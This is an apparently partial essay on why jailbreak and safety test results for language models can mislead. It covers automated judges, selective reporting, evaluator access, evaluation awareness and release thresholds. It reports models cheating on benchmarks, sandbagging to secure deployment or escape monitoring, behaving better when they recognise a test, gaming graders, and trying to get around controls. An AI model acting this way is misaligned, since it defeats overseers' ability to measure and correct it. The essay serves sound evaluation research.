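*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. The researchers collected 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave to plain requests and attacks, and had people label them. They tested four published judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and many did little better than guessing. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries many small variations of a request, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

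These were unusually hard cases, because another automated judge had already flagged every answer as harmful. The study therefore doesn't show that judges are near chance on ordinary refusals. It also can't show how much harm judges miss, since nobody read the answers that the initial judge had not flagged. Reading those would take a lot of work. In the worked example, a person would have to read about 486 unflagged answers, on average, to find one of the 20 harmful ones that the judge missed.

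The human labels depended on how harm was defined. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, instead asked whether someone could carry out the instructions. Their system splits an answer into steps, checks each one with a web search, and checks that their order is workable. On three of four public collections, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers that earlier judges had counted as successes.

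This system also makes many mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers that language models had written to sound harmful but be wrong. It classified 42.2% of them as successful jailbreaks, while five other methods classified between 57.1% and 95.5% that way.

Judging whether the model complied is the right way for a developer to check whether refusal training worked, but judging whether the instructions would work is more useful for estimating the danger to the public. If a developer reports a low rate without saying which standard the judge applied, readers can't tell what the rate means.

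Treating inflated rates as a safety margin would be a mistake, because the 20 missed answers in the example might include the most dangerous ones, and a model may write harmful answers in a style that a particular judge tends to miss.

### Choices that improve a result

Ulurmak and Kurban describe a test score as a stand-in for the property people care about. When developers work to improve the score, it can rise without the property improving to match, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

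Training on the test is the simplest way this can happen. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of a popular school mathematics test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this. A tester could make the same comparison for safety by writing new restricted requests that match an old collection in subject and difficulty. Spelda and Stritecky point out that without such a comparison, outsiders can't verify that a test was new to a model whose training data is secret.

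Developers can also get a better result by testing several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and releasing the one that scores best. If ten checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 200 different requests, the lowest measured rate will average about 2.8%. A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint would remove this bias.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Meta's published score also came from an experimental version, not the model that people could download. Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences rather than safety, but a developer could select a favourable safety result in the same way. Medical researchers guard against this by registering a trial before it starts. A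 developer could likewise announce the model version, requests, number of samples and judge before testing, then publish the result whatever it was.

Testers sometimes have a good reason to test a version that differs from the released product. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. Relaxing them helped the companies examine the models' own training, and they disclosed the change. But the results don't measure how often an attacker would have succeeded against the complete products.

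Short testing periods can also hide problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess whether the model was aligned. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR was studying how much the model could speed up AI research, not whether it could be jailbroken. But a few days can matter in jailbreak testing too, as they did in Anthropic's week-long public challenge.

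Even when testers have enough time, the public may see only part of what they found. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. That is a serious reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't weigh the safety concern against the commercial interest without seeing the evidence.

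### Do tests only make safety claims acceptable?

In their other 2025 paper, on security practices, Spelda and Stritecky offer an explanation of why people accept safety claims that tests cannot prove. They build on the political sociologist Didier Bigo's work on how institutions manage public unease over matters such as migration and terrorism. They argue that AI developers acknowledge the risks, announce research to address them, and point to safety training and red teaming as evidence that they are already acting. The public and regulators then accept the claim of safety, although the developers still can't guarantee it.

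Spelda and Stritecky draw on a 2024 review by Michael Feffer and colleagues, who warned that red teaming can become "security theater". The reviewers found that "red teaming" covers many different procedures, that paid online workers tend to test the easiest weaknesses, and that the experts mostly come from universities and AI companies. There was also no standard for what a red-teaming report should disclose. Spelda and Stritecky add that repeating the test with the same kinds of people won't necessarily cover more of the risks.

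Spelda and Stritecky's main example of political influence is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order gave red teaming a role in finding harmful capabilities, and they take this as a sign that the government had accepted safety training and red teaming as sufficient. The order is weak evidence for this explanation, since officials may have relied on red teaming because they had nothing better, which Spelda and Stritecky call "perhaps understandable".

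This criticism is hard to reconcile with their argument from computational hardness, which they finished only a month after the journal published the security-practices paper. In that paper, they treat the lack of a guarantee as a reason to distrust what developers say about their tests, but in the other they argue that the hardness that rules out a guarantee could provide a strong justification for testing.

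The two papers are compatible if "justification" means only that a developer is right to test because no better procedure is available. The developer can still be wrong to tell the public that the tests show the model is safe. On this reading, the hardness argument supports testing, and the security-practices paper criticizes the conclusions that developers encourage people to draw from it. But the papers still conflict if the hardness argument is supposed to justify releasing a model. A company could cite the theorem to make its safety claims more convincing without changing the model, which is the kind of reassurance that the security-practices paper criticizes.

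The papers also differ on what should be made public. The security-practices paper favours openly published training data, partly because outsiders can then check which tests are new to a model. The hardness argument holds only if the safe responses stay secret. Spelda and Stritecky propose publishing people's preferences while hiding the training examples. This would allow public participation, but outsiders still couldn't check whether the developer had trained on the test.

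The security-practices paper also recommends using small models for specific jobs, such as matching candidates with vacancies, because developers can test a narrow range of tasks more thoroughly. Under the hardness argument, a narrower model might have fewer safe responses, which might make its mistakes easier for everyone, including attackers, to predict. The narrower model would probably still be better, since the developer could find and repair more of its mistakes. If so, developers should tolerate unpredictability when they can't avoid it, but not try to preserve it as a source of safety.

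### Outside testers and their access

Independent testers have less reason to choose flattering results, but they depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies had started carrying out these pledges by the end of November, but on quite different terms.

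Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Jailbreakers' requests are much closer to SecureBio's subject than to METR's work on AI research, so the evaluators with the best access are not necessarily the ones checking resistance to misuse.

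On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The checkpoints and training data could help assessors detect whether a developer had trained a model on a test or picked a version that scored well by chance.

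Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment.

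Evaluators who rely on interviews will also learn less if employees fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this.

Financial ties to developers also limit evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to act as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, according to NDTV's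 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. However, it uses free model access from developers, which it could lose if a developer ended the relationship.

Outside reviewers have nevertheless disagreed with developers in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's reasoning much better than its measurements. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

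*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. This protects users while a weakness is still open. The published report should give the results from before and after the fixes, because a reader who sees only the later results can't tell how much the company's own tests had missed.

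Both pledges were voluntary, and so is the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, which calls for independent outside auditors. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI says its new programme supports its commitments under it, but a company that falls short faces no legal penalty. With Illinois's audit law and California's registry of auditors, the state sets the terms instead. A law can require a company to admit auditors it would rather not invite, and a registry can make it easier to check who they are. To prevent selective reporting, the rules would also have to cover which version the auditors test, what they can see and what they may publish.

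Better access doesn't correct measurement errors. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Independent investigators can therefore have the same problem as a developer who relies on an automated judge, and they too need people to check a sample of what the program passed as well as what it flagged.

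## Models that behave differently when they are tested

More careful judging and better access can correct many errors in a test, but they don't help if the model behaves differently when it is tested. The bounds that testers calculate from failed attacks assume that a model treats a tester's prompt as it would treat the same prompt from a user. If it doesn't, more tests only measure its behavior under test more precisely, just as a larger poll doesn't correct for voters who lie to pollsters.

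For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of attacks in ordinary use but to only 1% of the attacks it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured attack success rate is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

Making more attempts reduces the error from small samples, but not the error from a model behaving differently when it is tested. After 100,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7% to 1.9%, yet the rate in ordinary use would be nearly three times as high.

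### Recognising a test, sandbagging and cheating

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It distorts a test's result only if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test, and the result can then overstate or understate the model's safety. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

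A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon, because developers use the scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. A misleadingly low score could lead them to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), people with bad intentions might train a model to fail such tests. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model lowers its own scores to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

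Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, so a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. The testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

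A model can exploit a loophole in a test without recognising that it is being tested, but recognition can help. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark its question came from and then found the answer key.

### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random transcript from a test as more test-like than a random one from real use. A model that guesses would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

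Li and colleagues updated this experiment in 2026 with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

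These scores depend partly on how the researchers built the collection. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than conversations with other models, so a different mixture of transcripts could change the ranking. The real conversations also came from public sources and may not resemble any developer's traffic. The method also assumes that models answer honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers would seem unaware, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ruled this out.

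Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activations, separated test prompts from deployment prompts in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

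If a model recognises only some tests, the others can still provide evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose 3,000 attacks fail, but the model recognised 80% of them as tests, and those failures provide no evidence about ordinary use. The remaining 600 give a 95% upper bound on the attack success rate of about 3/600, or 0.5%, instead of the 0.1% that all 3,000 would have given. If the model had recognised every test, there would be no bound. The calculation assumes that the 600 unrecognised attacks are typical of what real attackers would send.

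### A rise in awareness during training

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had grown while OpenAI was training a model. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya analysed this in a post that OpenAI published in March 2026. They studied a stage of o3's training in which reinforcement learning improved the model's capabilities before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training itself included no alignment tests.

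The same measure stayed at zero in tests of capability. A broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased in both. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer. A model rewarded by automatic graders can benefit from working out what a grader checks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo adds, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that researchers removed examples of test-related reasoning from the data for a small alignment training run, and awareness still rose.

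One of the tests gave the model a reason to sandbag by telling it that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more and more about being evaluated during capability training. When the researchers reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block deployment, they found no such increase. In the original test, the share of samples with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% after capability training to 10.8% in the released model.

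The released model looked much better in another test, which tempted it to falsify safety records. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the same two stages, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI said it could not yet tell which.

Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about a model's awareness of being tested should state the conditions, the denominator and the scoring method. Hobbhahn recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, whereas Li and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that it did so in up to a third of runs. Both could be right, because the second figure covers only runs in which the model schemed. Neither figure counts awareness that the model didn't express.

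### Changing awareness and measuring behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the rest of the test the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the model's written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Hobbhahn calls the change statistically clear, but it was only partial, possibly because the model had other motives or because some awareness remained after the edits.

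Anthropic has used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means strengthening or weakening particular internal activations while the model runs. Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model's outputs then contained fewer mentions of being tested, and the model misbehaved more.

A similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 is the most relevant to jailbreaks. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions. The card concludes that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the tests suggested. It also suggests that representing a request as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the same representations would help it resist real attackers,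 and suppressing them would make the model look less safe than it is. Anthropic could check this by seeing whether these representations are active when real users attempt misuse.

OpenAI has found that a test can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, and that the models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

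The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the agents only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

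A small experiment with a newer model is consistent with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed something about what the test was for, as well as that it was a test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

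Anthropic has also trained a model whose misbehaviour depends on a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked. It did help when the researchers told it that someone would grade its answer and made the grader visible. A test without a visible grader would not have revealed this behaviour.

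### What developers concede

Anthropic's system cards now acknowledge that a model's awareness of being tested weakens their findings, but they give readers little help in adjusting for it. The Claude Sonnet 5 card says that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being tested, and that it didn't always say so.

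The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 estimates how often awareness of being tested influenced the model's behavior. An investigating program examined the model's internal activations during simulated scenarios, and a judge scored the strength of that influence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

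If those 43% were worthless as evidence and the rest were sound, the loss would be manageable. A developer with 3,000 clean tests would still have 1,710 usable ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The larger worry is that the other 57% may be unsound too. According to Business Standard's summary, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

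### One model, three scores

METR (2026) had to decide how to handle cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

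METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
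| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

An invented example shows why the differences are so large. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the model's time horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the first two rules and longer under the third.

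Each rule for scoring cheating relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Leaving it out assumes the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but for GPT-5.6 Sol this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting it as success treats exploiting a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. That would be wrong for a measure of programming skill, though an evaluator worried about hacking might consider the exploit the more important finding.

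METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's capabilities were not far beyond the existing state of the art and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and relied little on the test that was meant to inform them.

METR also drew some reassurance from the misbehaviour. The model had cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught and reported incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

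### Hidden rules that fit every test

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a much more general claim in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that no test can exclude a hidden, misaligned interpretation of a model's goals. His example compares two rules:

- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie.

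Any observation made before that midnight fits both rules. The date has passed, but a later date would make the same point. Arvan says there are infinitely many such rules and that researchers can test only a tiny part of the situations a model might face. He concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion of safety, and he extends this conclusion to research on models' internal workings.

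Arvan is right that the evidence fits both rules, but the same is true of every conclusion from experience. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until some future date and then blue". Few people conclude that we know nothing about emeralds, because they give the second rule very little weight. Arvan wants police, military and social practices to deter misbehaviour by AI, as they do with people. But a record of obedience under deterrence also fits the rule "obey until nobody can stop me", so his remedy requires the same kind of judgement.

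Some hidden rules therefore deserve more weight than others. A rule that changes the model's behaviour at a particular midnight deserves very little, because nothing in training would favour that midnight over another. The rule "refuse only when this looks like a test" is more plausible because training can reward attention to graders, models can often recognise tests, and some experiments have changed models' behaviour by changing that recognition. Arvan also argues that a misaligned system would do best to hide its goals. That is a better reason for concern than the infinite number of possible rules.

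Some tests can also tell such a rule apart from its harmless rival. Let A be the rule "always refuse" and B the rule "refuse only when this looks like a test". By Bayes' theorem,

odds of B against A after testing = odds before × P(results | B) / P(results | A)

If the model recognises every test, it refuses in the same way under A and B, so even a million passed tests leave the odds unchanged. But suppose it fails to recognise 600 tests, and under B it has a 1% chance of complying with each. The chance of 600 refusals is then 100% under A and 0.99^600, or about 0.24%, under B, so seeing 600 refusals reduces the odds of B by a factor of more than 400. Arvan's argument holds for tests that the model recognises, and testers can weaken it by making tests that the model doesn't recognise.

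### Making tests less recognisable

Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, with limited success so far. Business Standard reports that Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. A simulated tool that returns slightly inconsistent data can be enough to reveal the test. Li and colleagues pooled the ratings of three leading models and found that a subset of current benchmarks had an average score above 0.83, on a scale where 1 means that every question was rated a test.

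Realism is also hard to define when the model has false beliefs about the world. Hobbhahn describes a scenario in which Apollo wanted a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series to believe something about its successor. The model didn't believe that anything called o4 existed, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario until the model found it plausible.

Reading internal activations can reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple yes-or-no probe generalised well, and that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 wrongly ranks three in ten pairs of positive and negative examples, so it can flag suspicious results more reliably than it can show that a model is unaware. According to Mowshowitz, steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests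 less often but had little effect on its unexpressed awareness. Outsiders usually can't use either method on closed models. Hobbhahn worries that any attempt to reduce awareness could just make it less visible.

Comparing tests with real use measures the error directly. In OpenAI's comparison, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank them even though it understated how well they all behaved. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. The comparison also requires data from real use, which a developer doesn't have before a model's first deployment, and a few months of ordinary use may not include the rare situation the developer most wants to know about.

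OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these agents have found models breaking rules to finish their tasks, in some cases by trying to get around the controls on them. Such audits can find problems that a fixed test misses, but the model may also recognise that it is being audited.

### Safety symmetry with an active model

Spelda and Stritecky's safety symmetry between responsible and malicious users assumes that the model is passive, so a prompt is equally likely to cause a mistake whether a tester or an attacker sends it. The evidence on evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Even if testers and attackers drew their prompts from the same pool, they could get different results, because the tools, files and earlier messages around a prompt can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

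Attackers may be able to exploit this difference. Someone attacking Hacker Opus could present a harmful request as a graded task. An attacker facing a model that is more careful when it is being tested would try to make the request look like ordinary work.

There is still little evidence that awareness of being tested matters for jailbreaks in particular. Most of the experiments involve agents that break rules without an attacker's help, and suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.6 increased its cooperation with misuse only modestly. But the possibility complicates the repair step in Spelda and Stritecky's argument. A model retrained on a successful attack may have learned to refuse the request in general, or only when it resembles the test that exposed the weakness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training could keep selecting for such test-specific behaviour after release if developers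 turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and train models to pass them. To find out what a repair has taught the model, the developer needs a new test that the model doesn't recognise as a test.

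## When test results can support a release

Even when a test is well designed and the model doesn't recognise it as a test, the developer still has to decide whether the result is good enough. Spelda and Stritecky look for part of the answer in Gerhard Schurz's mathematically precise defence of induction.

### Learning from the errors of every available method

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that the past success of induction cannot justify it, because that argument already relies on induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable. He instead offers an optimality justification, which aims to show only that a method does about as well as the best one available, even if all the available methods do badly.

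His argument uses a repeated forecasting game. Suppose a developer has ten methods for forecasting whether a red-teaming prompt will produce a harmful answer. In each round, every method gives a number between 0 and 1, and the developer combines the ten numbers into one forecast. A judge then reports 1 for a harmful answer or 0 for a safe one. The loss is the distance between a forecast and the judge's report. Regret is the developer's total loss minus the lowest total loss among the ten methods.

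The developer's forecast is a weighted average of the methods' forecasts. The weight of method i is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is that method's total loss so far and η controls how quickly methods that do badly lose weight. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.136. At that setting, a method whose total loss is 30 higher than the leader's has less than 2% of the leader's weight. Copying only the leader would be unsafe because, as Schurz (2023) points out in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, a deceptive method could do well until someone copied it and then start to fail.

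Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction Learning and Games*, prove that with N methods and T rounds, the regret per round is at most

√( ln N / (2T) )

For N = 10 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 0.034. The proof assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average loss of the separate forecasts. It also assumes that the developer knows T in advance and can set η accordingly. If T is unknown, a version of the method that adjusts η over time has a bound of about 0.068, and Schurz uses a simpler formula that gives 0.085. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) showed that the smallest of these bounds matches the worst case for this way of combining methods, so no proof could lower it.

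The theorem assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. That makes it attractive for red teaming, where attackers change their methods. It also means the guarantee would be the same if the Littlestone dimension were easy to compute.

A developer can have a small regret and still forecast poorly. If the best of the ten methods has an average loss of 0.40, the developer's average loss is guaranteed only not to exceed 0.434, which is not much better than forecasting 0.5 every time. If all ten methods overlook a new kind of attack, the developer may have no regret and still miss it. Schurz acknowledges that his procedure cannot succeed without competent methods, and recommends looking for better ones. For a developer, this would mean finding new kinds of testers while continuing to score the existing ones.

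Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz can at best justify following the most successful method for now. Schurz replies that scientific theories are in the same position, since new evidence can overturn them too. A developer that hosts a model can act on a justification that holds only for now, because it can withdraw the model when the evidence changes, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

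### Why a small average can hide a disaster

Schurz extends his theorem from forecasts to actions by treating the choice of an action as a forecast that the action will do best. A developer might therefore try to apply the theorem directly to release decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, 999 could turn out as well as under the best available policy, while the other causes a disaster that the best policy would have avoided. If the disaster counts as a loss of 1, the regret per decision is 0.001, well below the bound of 0.034.

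Assigning a larger loss to a disaster doesn't help, because the theorem requires every loss to be between 0 and 1. If a disaster has a loss of 1, the bound allows a total regret of about 34 over 1,000 decisions, which could mean about 34 more disasters than under the best policy. The guarantee improves with more rounds, but a bad enough disaster could prevent any further rounds.

Regret is a sensible standard for frequent, minor mistakes, such as refusing a harmless question or letting through an insult, because a developer can learn from thousands of them and end up close to the best available policy. For rare and irreversible harm, the developer needs a rule that accounts for the size of the harm.

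### The same test record with different stakes

A simple rule of this kind multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × average harm per success

The developer releases the model only if the result is below a limit chosen in advance and the benefits outweigh it. Suppose two models have each passed 3,000 attacks without a failure. By the 3/n bound, the success rate of similar attacks is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The other figures in this example are invented:

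| | Shopping assistant | Model with knowledge of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Upper bound on the success rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Successes per year, at the bound | 10 | 10 |
| Average harm per success | $50 | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year, at the bound | $500 | $100 million |
| Limit | $10,000 | $1 million |

The average harm of $10 million per successful jailbreak reflects a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The tests support releasing the shopping assistant if its benefits exceed $500 a year and attackers resemble the testers. They don't support releasing the other model, because its expected harm could be 100 times the $1 million limit. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a successful jailbreak, instead of 3,000, to show that its expected harm is within that limit.

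The weapons model might still bring benefits worth $200 million a year, more than the $100 million in expected harm. Someone who cared only about the net benefit would release it. One reason for a separate limit is that the people who would suffer in a disaster may not be the people who benefit. Another is that the $100 million represents a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, even though it sounds like a regular yearly cost.

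The $100 million is also an upper bound, not an estimate. The true success rate may be zero, in which case the model is harmless in this respect and holding it back costs society $200 million a year. We can't tell from the test record whether the rate is zero, so the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

### Tests as one premise in a safety case

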